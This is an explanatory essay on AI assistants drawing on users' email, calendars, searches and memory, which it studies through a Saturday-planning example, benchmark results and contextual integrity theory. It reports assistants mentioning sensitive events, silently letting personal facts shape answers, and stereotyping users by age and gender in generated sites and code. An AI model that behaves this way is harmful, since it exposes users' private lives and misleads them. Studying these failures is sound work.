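# Should an AI assistant use personal information the user never shared in the conversation?

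## What an assistant can know before the user types anything

AI assistants such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT answer questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks. Early chatbots could use little beyond their training and what the user had just typed. Newer ones can also open the user's email, calendar and photos, look up recent searches, and retrieve remarks from earlier chats. Here, an assistant is the AI system that answers or acts for a particular user, together with the tools and data it can reach. Unshared information is personal information that the assistant can use but the user did not give in the current conversation.

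Some uses of unshared information are hardly controversial. A user who asks when their flight leaves wants the assistant to open the airline's email. But many questions don't indicate which records the user has in mind.

Suppose a user types only "What should I do on Saturday?" The assistant has access to four possibly relevant records: a past restaurant booking in the user's email, a clinic appointment in the calendar, recent searches about early pregnancy, and a friend's message showing that the user has just separated from a partner. A stranger could answer the question by suggesting a market or a museum. With these records, the assistant might suggest a restaurant like the one in the booking, which most people would consider good service. It might also recommend a prenatal yoga class. Or it might leave out the restaurant, because the couple may have eaten there together, and suggest an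 evening with friends without explaining why.

### Where the facts come from

The searches are part of the user's account history, the records a company keeps of what a person has done in its services. The user typed them into a search box, probably without imagining that they would be used to plan a weekend. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's technical account of how Gemini uses personal data, presents this as an extension of an old practice. Google has used history to inform its search results for years. Someone who searches for "running shoes", for example, usually wants the brands and styles they already like.

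The booking and the appointment come from connected apps, services whose contents the user has let the assistant read. Someone else often wrote these records, such as the restaurant that sent the confirmation or the clinic that may have sent the calendar invitation. Companies differ in how much their assistants need these connections. Google already holds a Gmail user's mail and searches, which Woodward (2026) counts as an advantage in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* because the user doesn't have to send sensitive data anywhere new. OpenAI starts with much less data and has to ask users for access. It added connections to Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar in October 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), and it also lets users link financial accounts and health information.

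None of the four records comes from memory, which stores facts from earlier conversations for use in later ones. If the user had told the assistant in the spring that crowds make them anxious, a good answer about Saturday would leave out the street festival. The user would have shared that fact with the assistant themselves, but in an earlier conversation and perhaps about another matter. Meta advertises this ability in its Muse assistant, which launched in September 2026. *Introducing Muse* (2026) says Muse can "act on details that person only mentioned once".

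The user did not write the friend's message and may not have wanted anyone to write it. The message also concerns the former partner, who may have no dealings with the assistant. Messages like this one can add to a social graph, a record of who a person knows and how they are related. Social Media Today reported that Muse connects to the user's Facebook and Instagram profiles. In one of Meta's examples, Muse recalls friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. Time's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) drew on Muse's internal instructions to describe the running files it keeps on users and their contacts.

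An assistant can also infer things about the user that no record contains. The four records don't include a pregnancy, but the searches suggest one and the clinic appointment makes it more likely. With the friend's message, the assistant could infer that the user is newly alone and perhaps expecting a child, which the user may not have told anyone. This may be wrong, since the user could be searching on a sister's behalf and visiting the clinic about a knee. Such inferences are a normal part of the product. According to Google's current help page for Gemini, *About personalization with Connected Apps*, Google uses a person's photos, depending on their settings, to infer their interests, their relationships to the people pictured and where they have been. It does this partly by associating the user's face with locations and timestamps.

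### Access, use and mention

Saying that an assistant "uses" a personal fact can mean any of three things. The assistant may have access to the fact, meaning that a request it can make would return it. The fact may shape an answer, meaning that the advice would have been different without it. Or the assistant may mention the fact, either by stating it or by revealing enough for the user to see where the advice came from.

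An assistant can have access to a personal fact without mentioning it or using it to shape an answer. With full access to the user's calendar, it may answer the Saturday question with the same list of markets it would have given anyone. It may mention the clinic appointment above that list but leave the list unchanged. Or it may drop a wine tasting because of the user's pregnancy searches and give no reason. In this last case, called silent use, a personal fact shapes the answer without appearing in it. The user can't easily object, because a deliberate omission looks just like an oversight.

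An outside observer also can't easily tell whether a fact shaped an answer. A language model computes each word of its reply from all the text it is given, so a record in that text can influence its suggestions without any identifiable step at which the model uses it. The definition does suggest a way to test for this, which is to remove the record, ask again and compare the answers. Google offers a crude version of this test by letting users regenerate a Gemini answer without personalization. But that removes every personal record at once, and models vary their answers from one run to the next anyway, so a single comparison proves little.

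The products already make some of these distinctions. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings that "control how an app is used once access is available", which are separate from connecting an account. A user can therefore link a calendar and still control when ChatGPT may read it. Woodward writes that Gemini "will try to reference or explain" the information it took from connected sources, and that users can ask for more if it does not. This is a statement of intent, so Gemini could still use a good deal of information without mentioning it.

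### How Personal Intelligence assembles an answer

Google's Personal Intelligence feature connects Gemini to a user's Google apps. Google released it in beta in the United States on January 14, 2026, to paid AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers. Venkatachary's main worked example is a request for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip. The same steps apply to Saturday.

The system first sorts the request by how personal it is. General questions get a fast answer with no personal data in it. More personal ones take longer, and the user may see the word "Personalizing" while waiting. The Saturday question is only about the user's own time, so the system would presumably treat it as personal.

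Next the model makes tool calls, which are short structured messages that other software carries out before returning the result. In the restaurant example, the model searches recent emails for the trip, then looks at past restaurant reservations, which the request didn't mention, for evidence of what the user enjoys. Venkatachary says it can also draw on photos, earlier Gemini chats, Search queries and YouTube history. For Saturday, the obvious first call retrieves the calendar entries for that date. If the clinic appointment is that day, the result will include it, whatever it is about. A second call might search email for past outings and find the booking.

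Matching words will not get a search of this kind very far, because an email that confirms a table for two never contains the phrase "things this person likes". Google's system builds on a technique called dense retrieval. An embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The query gets a vector as well. A common way to score a stored passage *d* against a query *q* is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

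cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

A score closer to 1 means the passage is closer in meaning to the question, and the system returns the passages that score highest. Venkatachary names Google's Gemini Embeddings as part of the groundwork but does not give the scoring rule. Any score of this type measures closeness of topic, not whether a passage was written in confidence. If the friend wrote "so sorry about the two of you, come and stay at the weekend", the message is a strong match for a question about weekend plans.

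All this can return far more than the model can read. Gemini 3, the model behind the feature at launch, has a context window (its working memory for a single answer) of one million tokens. A token is a piece of text usually a little shorter than an English word. A user's emails and photos alone often exceed the window "by orders of magnitude", Venkatachary writes. If the archive is one hundred times the size of the window, at least 99 percent of it has to be left out of any one answer. Google calls its method for choosing what to include "context packing". The system identifies the pieces that seem appropriate to the request, synthesizes them and puts the result into working memory.

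According to Google's help page, Gemini may answer from summaries, excerpts and inferences instead of the original emails and files, although a short email may be included in full. A summary of a friend's email might therefore tell the model that the user recently separated, but leave out the friend's tone and any doubt about the facts. A record can affect the wording of an answer only if it enters the model's working memory, in full or in summary, and once there it may do so even if the model has been instructed to ignore it.

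Finally, the model writes the answer. Google adds a guardrail for sensitive subjects, under which Gemini is meant to avoid "proactive assumptions" about data such as the user's health, though it will discuss that data if the user asks. Under that rule, the answer should not mention the prenatal yoga class. Venkatachary does not specify where the guardrail acts. It could keep the searches out of the tool calls, discard them at packing, or only restrain the model once it has them. The difference would matter to a user who objects to the assistant looking at the searches at all. It is also unclear whether a separation counts as sensitive in the way that health does. Google concedes that the feature makes mistakes, such as relying too heavily on a single interest.

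For now, this kind of retrieval begins with a request. Venkatachary expects the architecture to move toward using personal information as "a continuous stream of context to inform every interaction", always with the user's permission.

### What Gemini can reach today

At launch, users could connect Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. Google's current help page has a longer list:

- Google Workspace, which takes in Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Keep, Tasks, Chat and Meet
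- Search services, which include Search itself, Maps (except its Timeline), Shopping, Flights, Hotels, Translate and News
- Contacts, both from Google Contacts and from the user's signed-in device
- Google Wallet and payments services
- Google Photos, for eligible users
- YouTube

Through connected apps, Gemini can use emails, files, events, photos and videos, along with contacts' phone numbers, addresses and birthdays. It can also use payment methods and information about financial accounts the user has linked through services such as Plaid. It gets the user's location too, which Google takes from their IP address, device and content. Google warns that the data may concern race, religion or health, or be confidential. Gemini can also use data that arrives in an app after the user connects it.

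The list covers all four of the Saturday records if the friend wrote by email or Google Chat, but it would not cover a WhatsApp message. Three of the four come under the Workspace entry, so a user who connects Workspace to let Gemini find old restaurant bookings has also connected the clinic appointment and the friend's message. The searches come under a separate entry, Search services.

The app connections were off by default when Google launched the feature, and users choose which apps to connect. Memory has a separate setting, so a person who disconnects every app may still get answers that draw on past chats. Another setting lets Google save contact information from the user's devices, and Gemini can use those contacts even if the user hasn't connected Contacts.

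### Muse and Dots

Muse and OpenAI's Dots are agents that keep working between conversations and can act for the user, for instance by sending an email or making a purchase.

Meta launched Muse, its personal AI agent, on September 8, 2026, for adults in the United States, who can message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. According to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine, in effect a separate computer in the cloud, which holds both the agent and the user's data. SiliconANGLE reported that Muse needs connections to email, calendar, financial, health and fitness, and smart-home apps to do its work. With Facebook and Instagram profiles as well, it can draw on more areas of a person's life than Gemini's list covers, especially their social life.

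Within weeks of Muse's launch, more than three million people were giving it at least one prompt a week, according to internal figures in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts a month and a half after the launch. Setting up an account is a weak sign of use. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, put the share of people who use their Muse daily at about 25 percent, which would be roughly two and a half million people. Zuckerberg also named connecting email and calendars as one of the popular uses. Meta opened Muse to users in the European Union in December, according to its announcement in *Meet Muse* (2026).

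OpenAI introduced Dots on September 29, 2026, as a ChatGPT feature for subscribers who paid at least $100 a month. On December 2 it extended them to the $20 Plus plan and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI explains in *Getting started with your dot* that a dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory and works with its own computer and any apps the user connects. The user chooses what it may do alone and can pause it at any time. In late October OpenAI began to let some subscribers exchange text messages with their dot. The company says this does not give the dot access to their other text conversations, so a friend's text about a breakup would not reach it by that route.

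Agents of this type can act before the user asks the Saturday question. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of a dot that catches an unexpected rise in the user's internet bill and one that notices a price cut on a television the user bought weeks earlier, then starts a refund request once the user approves. To help in these cases, the dot must go through bills and receipts that nobody asked it about. A dot with access to the user's calendar could propose plans for Saturday on Thursday night, with no question from which to judge what the user wanted it to consider.

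An assistant can also pass personal information to other services. When ChatGPT uses a connected app, it may send the app relevant parts of the conversation and, if Memory is on and the permissions allow it, relevant memories, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*. For example, if ChatGPT books a table through a restaurant app, it could send the app something the user told it months ago.

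## What personal data adds to an answer, and what it spoils

Without personal data, an assistant has to give everyone who asks "What should I do on Saturday?" much the same list, or ask them questions first. The first argument for using unshared information is that the list may not suit the user and the questions take time to answer.

Using personal data can save people effort. Without it, someone who wants new tires has to look up their car's make and model and type them in, although an old insurance email probably contains both. Venkatachary uses tires as an example of a search that Gemini can now tailor to the user's own car. Some disabled users describe relief at not having to explain their needs again in every conversation. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), Entezami and Endres watched 20 people build personal websites with their own ChatGPT accounts. ChatGPT filled in one participant's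 professional skills from earlier work on her CV, and she said she "didn't have to change that at all".

People also leave things out because they don't think of them as part of the question. For *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 test cases from conversations with a widely used Chinese assistant, starting from sessions in which the user had given negative feedback. Long-windedness, misread intent and unfinished tasks accounted for 63.8 percent of the failures, and factual errors for only 6.8 percent. An assistant that could check the user's calendar and past bookings might misread fewer requests, but its answers wouldn't necessarily be shorter.

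The strongest argument for using personal data is that general advice can harm particular people. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about health and finance. Another model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a specific person whose profile a professional had written. The same answers scored 5 ("safe") for a generic user but 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable people, such as someone with both heavy debts and a chronic illness.

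The second half of the study suggests that having users mention their circumstances is a poor remedy. The researchers asked regular chatbot users which facts they would be likely to include, and added up to five of these to each question. The new answers were still less safe for vulnerable users than the generic rating suggested, and the gap remained when the researchers added the facts that professionals had ranked as most relevant. So people don't volunteer enough, but a model that has the relevant facts may still give unsafe advice. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone? (2025)* reported similar results for 18 older models, using more than 150 user profiles. Kempermann and colleagues relied on a model's ratings and did not check them against clinicians or financial advisers at scale, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

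### The nut allergy

Suppose the assistant can see an email from a clinic that records the user's severe nut allergy. The user asks for a macaron recipe without mentioning the allergy, and the assistant gives the traditional recipe, which contains almond flour.

If the clinic's email about the user's allergy is in the model's working memory, ignoring it looks wrong. A warning takes one sentence, while an allergic reaction can kill. True, the user knows about the allergy, can read the ingredients, and may be baking for someone else. Nobody would blame a cookbook for printing the same recipe, but a cookbook has no access to the email. A friend who had read it and passed on the recipe without mentioning the allergy would have let the user down, and "you didn't bring it up" would be a weak excuse.

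The case is less clear if the assistant had access to the email but never opened it. The assistant then didn't ignore any information, and any fault lies with the company that decided what the assistant should look up. It isn't obvious that a request for a recipe should trigger a search of someone's medical email.

The clinic appointment in the Saturday example is also health information, so sensitivity alone can't distinguish the two cases. Relevance distinguishes them better. A nut allergy changes which recipes are safe, whatever the user likes. The subject of the appointment affects Saturday's plans only if the assistant guesses that the user is pregnant. To avoid suggesting a museum tour at the same hour, the assistant needs only the appointment's time. The evidence for the allergy is also better, because the email states it outright. And a needless warning about nuts is a small nuisance,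 whereas suggesting a prenatal yoga class could be painful for someone who has miscarried.

These differences are matters of degree. If the assistant were about to recommend a wine tasting, the possible pregnancy would also matter for the user's safety, though the evidence for it would be weaker.

Current memory systems handle the allergy case badly. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents 125 tasks in which a personal fact changes the right answer to a request that seems unrelated to it. In one, a cat owner asks whether lilies would make a good centerpiece, and many lilies are poisonous to cats. The simulated user states the fact in one conversation and makes the request after 38 more sessions. GPT-5-mini answered 84.0 percent of the requests correctly when the fact was in the prompt, but no configuration got above 16.0 percent when the system had to retrieve the fact first.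 Most of them could still report the fact when the user asked for it directly. One system correctly recalled a tree-nut allergy but still recommended macarons, which are usually made with almonds.

The cause is searching by similarity, as Gemini's dense retrieval does. A note about tree nuts is not close in meaning to a request for macarons, even though macarons are made with almonds. The model would recognize the link if it saw both texts, but the notes are selected before the model sees them. Letting a system search up to fifteen times didn't help much, and it reached 7.2 percent at best.

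Li and colleagues then tried a cruder method. They kept a text file of at most 200 lines about the user, had a model update it after every session, and included the whole file in every prompt. The score rose to 68.8 percent, but they don't recommend this for real products because it exposes far more private information than a narrow lookup would. Taken to its conclusion, the argument from harm would mean showing the model the allergy on every request, along with many other private facts, since nobody can tell in advance which one a later question will depend on. Some of the 125 tasks involve partner violence or immigration status. The scoring also has no penalty for needless warnings, so a system could score well and still be exhausting to use.

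*Remember Before You're Asked (2026)* describes a narrower fix, in which a system tests itself with questions about its stored facts before the user needs them. In the paper's example, the system finds a severe nut allergy and a love of baking in separate records and merges them, so a later request for a quick snack recipe retrieves both. For the test query, the F1 score, which measures how well the system retrieves the needed records without returning others, rose from 0.28 to 0.94. This is only one example, but it suggests that a system could retrieve an allergy for questions about food without retrieving it for every question.

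Personal history can also lead an assistant to overlook a risk. *MemEvoBench (2026)* includes cases in which an assistant treats the lack of past allergy complaints as proof of no risk. In one, it tells the user to go ahead with the usual menu because it assumes colleagues with dietary needs will speak up.

### How much answers improve

The jump from 16 to 84 percent is probably close to the largest gain personal data can produce, because Li and colleagues kept only requests whose answers depended on one particular fact. Gains on more ordinary tasks look smaller.

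*PersonaFactor (2026)* tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on LaMP-QA, a test of personalized question answering, and varied how much of the user's history the model received. Scores rose quickly with the first few items and then leveled off. Adding more items after that sometimes lowered scores slightly, perhaps because irrelevant or competing preferences diluted the useful ones.

*APeB (2026)* had models pick the item a particular user would prefer from a list of candidates, with and without that user's history. A recommender system trained for this task improved substantially with the history, while general language models, including GPT-5.2, improved little. The history did contain usable information, since a user's own records worked better than shuffled ones. When the query was vague, six past records from the relevant category worked about as well as sixty. History helped more when the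 query was specific, which is some evidence against the claim that personal data is most useful when a request is vague.

Both results concern only the length of one kind of history, so they don't settle whether an assistant needs a whole mailbox to suggest a decent restaurant. It may not, if a handful of records brings most of the benefit, but a calendar may add something that no number of past purchases can.

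Such gains also call for caution because researchers often use another language model to score the answers. *PersEvalBench (2026)* tested five such judges on 403 scenarios and found them unreliable even when they had the user's full history. They did worst on answers that made too little use of that history, often faulting those answers for being too personal. People did substantially better, and the models did much better when comparing two answers than when rating one alone. Small differences between systems therefore deserve little weight, although judging errors could hardly produce a gap as large as the one Li and colleagues found.

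### Mistakes Google already knows about

Google published a list of known errors when it released Personal Intelligence. Venkatachary calls one of them "tunnel vision", which means giving a personal fact too much weight. In his examples, a user who likes coffee shops asks for an Australia itinerary and gets one built around coffee shops. Another asks what socks to buy, and the model suggests only running socks because the user has a marathon coming up.

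Gemini can also mistake someone else's interests for the user's. For example, it may suggest heavy metal concerts because of a receipt for tickets that were a birthday present for the user's brother. Shared household accounts make this more likely. The model sometimes gets relationships wrong too, mistaking a mother for a grandmother or a sibling for a friend.

Other errors concern time. The model may not notice a divorce or a death, and may suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left. It can wrongly report that an application deadline has passed. It tends to treat a receipt as proof that the user kept the item, so it might recommend the sequel to a book that the user returned the next day. Corrections don't always hold either. A user who tells Gemini that they don't usually eat steak may get a steakhouse recommendation a week later. When a user asks for a summary of the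 past month, Gemini may find only a fraction of what they did.

The restaurant booking looked like the safest of the four Saturday records, but several of these errors could spoil an answer that uses it. The user may have canceled the table, or the former partner may have chosen the restaurant. The assistant may also miss the separation and suggest the same place for two.

More data would prevent some of these mistakes. An assistant that read the friend's message would know about the separation and could drop the restaurant. But it would have to read more private mail, some of it written by other people. More data would not fix tunnel vision, because the user really does like coffee shops, and further evidence of that could make the itinerary worse. Venkatachary gives no figures for how often these errors occur.

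### Testing whether models hold back

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these failures. The researchers, from Meta, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT, started with more than a million anonymized social-media interactions and used GPT-5.5 to build 200 simulated users around them, with posts, messages, chats and calendars. They also added sensitive events such as breakups, miscarriages and job losses. The models they tested received each user's data as the full history, as a short written summary, as files to search, or through a memory system that retrieves individual facts.

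Five of the tasks test for over-personalization, the use of personal facts where they are irrelevant, stale, repetitive or unwelcome. For example, a model fails if it mentions the user's interest in facial surgery when asked to find a hotel. The table gives scores in percent for five of the eight configurations, and higher scores are better. It also includes a sixth task, which tests ordinary personalized answers, for comparison.

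| Task | GPT-5.5, full history | GPT-5.5, summary | Gemini 3.5 Flash, full history | Gemini 3.5 Flash, summary | Claude Opus 4.8, file search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a general question without forcing in personal facts | 85.2 | 77.9 | 75.1 | 78.0 | 87.3 |
| Help without mentioning a sensitive event | 64.2 | 63.1 | 38.0 | 60.2 | 73.1 |
| Leave out facts that the user has ruled out or that would be awkward | 78.5 | 73.2 | 59.7 | 70.7 | 83.4 |
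| Stop returning to one preference in chat | 96.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 | 98.2 | 80.5 |
| Stop recommending one topic in a feed | 76.0 | 84.7 | 67.3 | 78.0 | 61.3 |
| Give a well-personalized answer | 46.6 | 57.7 | 45.3 | 52.5 | 48.9 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini both did worst at withholding private information on the task about sensitive events. On that task, Gemini leaked private information in 36.6 percent of its answers when given the full history, compared with 6.5 percent when given a summary. These answers went only to the user, so the figures don't measure leaks to third parties.

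Jiang and colleagues suggest an "over-personalization tax", meaning that a model that gets better at using personal context may also overuse it. GPT-5.5's results fit this idea. When it worked from a summary, its personalized answers improved by 11 points, but its average on the first three tasks in the table fell from 75.4 to 71.0. Gemini, however, improved on both when it worked from a summary, with its average on those three tasks rising from 57.0 to 69.9. So better personalization doesn't have to reduce restraint, and the way a company supplies the data can matter as much as the choice of model.

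The type of fact also matters. Adding 40 posts about sensitive events to the summary lowered restraint scores by 2.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 5.5 points for Gemini, while adding 40 ordinary posts changed the scores by less than a point. This is a reason for Google's guardrail to keep the pregnancy searches from reaching the model at all.

Another task tested whether models stop using preferences that have expired, such as an interest in cruises after the cruise is over. GPT-5.5 relied on the expired preference in 25.7 percent of cases when it used a summary, and in 51.4 percent when it used the system that retrieves individual facts. A search for related material will easily find the old cruise plans, but their relevance to the topic doesn't show that they are out of date.

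The models also did poorly on the task with the most at stake, in which they had to notice from the user's data, without being asked, that the user was about to make a mistake. For example, the user might ask about a train to Newark when their calendar shows a flight from JFK airport in New York. Scores ranged from 8 to 13 percent. These were leading models in mid-2026 and the users were simulated, but the results give little support to the idea that an agent will reliably step in before something goes wrong.

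### When the answer depends on who is asking

The errors described so far involve facts that a reader could spot in the answer. Personal data can also change answers in ways no single user would notice, because each user sees only one version.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users ask the same 13 questions from their own accounts. The researchers compared the replies with those of the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, running without any user history. When asked for companies the user might like, the models recommended Tesla 93 percent of the time without a history and 35 percent of the time in people's own accounts.

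That variety may be a good thing, since people like different companies, but it is less welcome when a question has one right answer. On one medical question from a standard knowledge test, the users' accounts collectively gave all four possible answers, while the models without a history did not. However, the researchers had picked their four test questions because the answers already varied, and half of the people who began the survey dropped out. A chat product also differs from the bare model in ways other than its access to personal data.

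A second experiment avoids most of these problems. Wang and colleagues gave the models invented profiles or other people's old chats, then asked 514 knowledge questions that had nothing to do with this material. Gemini consistently scored lower with the material than without it. On 23 percent of the questions, GPT-4o mini with a chat history gave at least one answer that it had not given in ten runs without one. Both models are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

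Entezami and Endres found something similar when they had GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 generate 800 websites from prompts that differed only in the user's name and age. The prompts stated both facts, but an assistant could get either from the user's account. Half of the prompts asked for a personal site showing the user's hobbies and skills, without naming any, so the models made some up. In a sample of 60 DeepSeek sites, woodworking appeared on all 15 for older men and no others, and knitting or crochet appeared on all 15 for older women and no others. GPT-4.1 often credited young men with web development and young women with web design.

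The differences extended to the code. GPT-4.1 wrote shorter personal sites for older users, averaging about 138 lines against 165 for younger ones. DeepSeek's online shops had more files for men than for women, 5.5 on average against 4.3. Users' age and gender were no reason to write different code. Users can see a guess about their hobbies on the page and delete it, but few would think to ask whether their age or gender had affected the code.

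Thirteen of the 20 participants noticed that ChatGPT had personalized their site, and all their examples concerned the content rather than the design or code. They liked personalization when it saved work on the task at hand and disliked it when ChatGPT kept returning to something from an unrelated chat. Some wanted ChatGPT to remember the project but were less comfortable with it carrying personal details from one conversation to another.

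## Contextual integrity: whether the information fits the use

Those participants had given ChatGPT the details themselves, so secrecy can't explain their discomfort. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers another explanation. It holds that people keep their privacy when information about them flows according to the norms of the setting it belongs to. Mentioning a user's divorce may be fine in a chat about the divorce but out of place in one about a website.

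Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, developed the theory to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, where people have already let strangers see them. The political philosopher Michael Walzer had argued that each sphere of social life has its own principles for distributing goods. Nissenbaum added that each sphere also has its own norms for information, which cover what people may appropriately reveal there and where it may go afterward.

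Nissenbaum (2010) argued in *Privacy in Context* that people care most that personal information flows appropriately, and denied that the right to privacy is a right to control that information or restrict access to it. On this account, a patient loses no privacy by describing an embarrassing symptom to a doctor, and a user loses none when an assistant uses a personal fact appropriately. Such use therefore involves no trade-off between privacy and convenience.

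Some scholars who work with the theory find this too simple. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider (2026), in *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report*, summarize a talk by Sophia Wushanley about a doctor deciding whether to report a patient's disease to public health authorities. Wushanley suggested admitting that privacy often restricts the flow of information, and that other values can justify losing some privacy. On that view, a user might be right to give up a little privacy for a better restaurant suggestion.

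### Five parameters and two steps

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes every flow of information with five parameters:

- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information may pass from one party to another, such as confidentiality, purchase or a legal requirement

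Contextual integrity defines people by the roles they are playing, so a doctor who hears about an illness from a patient counts as a different recipient from the same doctor hearing about it at a party.

Leaving out a parameter can hide a change. Street cameras remove reciprocity from the transmission principle, because people in the street can look back at a passer-by but not at whoever is watching the camera's pictures. Defenders of the cameras sometimes leave this out when they argue that any passer-by could have seen the same people.

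Consent is one transmission principle among many. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) argued that people who accept a website's terms can't understand every fact relevant to their choice. Part of this problem is what she calls the transparency paradox. She therefore wanted norms specific to each setting to limit what websites may collect and share.

To judge a new practice, an evaluator first fills in the parameters and compares the information flow with the setting's established norms. A departure from those norms counts as a violation on its face, but the evaluator may still approve it after weighing the interests of the people affected, general ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting.

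Those purposes are the most distinctive part of the theory. The usual case for medical confidentiality is that leaks harm patients through discrimination or embarrassment. Nissenbaum adds that patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away, which damages health care itself. The same purpose can count against a patient's wishes, as when a doctor reports an infectious disease so officials can contain it.

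### The booking and the appointment

The table gives the parameters for two of the Saturday records, first as the records reached the user and then as the assistant might use them.

| Parameter | Booking, original message | Booking, in the Saturday answer | Appointment, original message | Appointment, in the Saturday answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Restaurant | User's email service | Clinic | User's calendar |
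| Recipient | User, as a customer | Assistant, as a leisure planner | User, as a patient | Assistant, as a leisure planner |
| Subject | User and any companion | User and any companion | User | User |
| Type of information | Time, place, party size | Taste in restaurants | Time, place, perhaps the kind of care | Possible pregnancy |
| Transmission principle | Routine business message | User connected the app for general help | Medical confidentiality | User connected the app for general help |

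The same four parameters change in both cases, but different norms apply to those changes. Hardly anyone thinks a restaurant booking should stay between the diner and the restaurant, and a human secretary who remembered it when planning a weekend would be doing the job well. The assistant's use of the booking therefore breaks no norm, unless the separation has made the restaurant a painful subject.

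Health information comes with much stricter norms, and people generally expect to choose who hears about a pregnancy and when. Medical confidentiality binds the clinic but not the patient, so the user was free to tell a leisure planner about the pregnancy. But an appointment in a connected calendar is weak evidence that the user chose to do so, because people put appointments in calendars so that they turn up on time, and this user may have connected the calendar only because it came bundled with the email.

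The appointment therefore needs the second step, and on balance the suggestion fails it. The user might like the prenatal yoga class, but the guess behind it may be wrong or painful, and someone else may see the screen. The suggestion could also work against the purposes of health care, because people who learn that clinic visits affect their weekend suggestions may start leaving those visits out of their calendars and then miss some.

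This verdict applies only to the possible pregnancy, not to the whole calendar entry. If the assistant uses only the fact that the user is busy from ten to eleven, the type of information is different, and the flow resembles what any secretary does. If the user asks which exercise classes are safe at the moment, the question is about health, and the assistant may need to consider the same appointment to answer it well.

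A single switch for the whole calendar can't account for any of this, and neither can a search that ranks records by similarity in meaning. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) argues that a memory system should store the setting in which a person provided each fact and check whether a later use suits that setting.

### "The company already has it"

A defender of the yoga suggestion could reply that nothing has happened to the user's privacy at all:

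1. The company already holds the data.
2. The answer goes only to the user.
3. People lose privacy only when someone new learns something about them.
4. So the user loses no privacy when the assistant uses the data.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so anyone who rejects it has to find a false one.

Google already holds the messages in a user's Gmail account, but OpenAI doesn't have the mail in an outside mailbox until the user connects it to ChatGPT. Even Google holds a message as a mail carrier, and permission to deliver a message doesn't include permission to use its contents to plan the recipient's weekend. Nissenbaum makes a similar point about Facebook. Users may accept that it has their posts and friend lists but still object if it works out their sexual orientation. If the norms let Facebook have that fact only when the user posts it, the restriction still applies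 when Facebook learns it by analysis.

This reply has a weakness, because contextual integrity judges flows between parties, and Gmail and Gemini belong to one company. A critic could say that no flow takes place, only a new use. Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who worked with Nissenbaum on formal versions of the theory, urged her to add use as a sixth parameter. Nissenbaum was "increasingly persuaded" that this might be necessary, partly because a company can get around limits on sharing data by buying the firm that holds it. The addition looks right for assistants, because it is simpler to say that the use changed than to treat Gmail and Gemini as separate recipients with different roles.

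Agents send emails and fill in forms, so their output often goes to people other than the user. ChatGPT may also share relevant memories with an app it uses to make a booking. Norms can even restrict what people may learn about themselves. Nissenbaum cites a US health privacy rule under which a patient may see psychotherapy notes only with the psychiatrist's approval. Such rules are unusual, but they reflect the common idea that when someone learns a fact about themselves, and from what source, can matter.

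*Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) connects privacy with eight values, including self-interpretation, the way people make sense of their own traits and lives. Seeing how an AI agent interprets them may force people to face a view of themselves they would otherwise have avoided. This sometimes helps them become more self-aware. But someone who has searched for early symptoms and not yet decided what to think may not want a list of weekend activities that implies a diagnosis.

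### Whether a machine's reading counts

The remaining premise is that people lose privacy only when someone new learns something. If an assistant isn't someone, it can read the whole mailbox without any loss of privacy. Richard Posner, then a US appeals court judge, made a similar argument about government surveillance in 2005. He reasoned that a computer's sifting of messages does not invade privacy, because a computer is not sentient, and that it keeps human officers from having to read most of them. According to Register and colleagues, the philosopher Kevin Macnish similarly argues that a recording by a security camera does not in itself amount to access, and so does not in itself diminish privacy.

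Register and colleagues deal with the disagreement by distinguishing weak from strong access. Access is weak when a system merely acquires personal information, as a camera or web tracker does, and strong when another subject perceives or understands it. The paper discusses understanding and consciousness as possible requirements for a system to have strong access.

If strong access requires conscious experience, Posner's view may hold for some time. If it requires only understanding what the information means, which is the test Macnish favors, an assistant may already be a better candidate for strong access than the cameras he had in mind. Unlike a security camera, Gemini can summarize an email from a clinic and work out what it implies. Philosophers still dispute whether that is understanding in the relevant sense.

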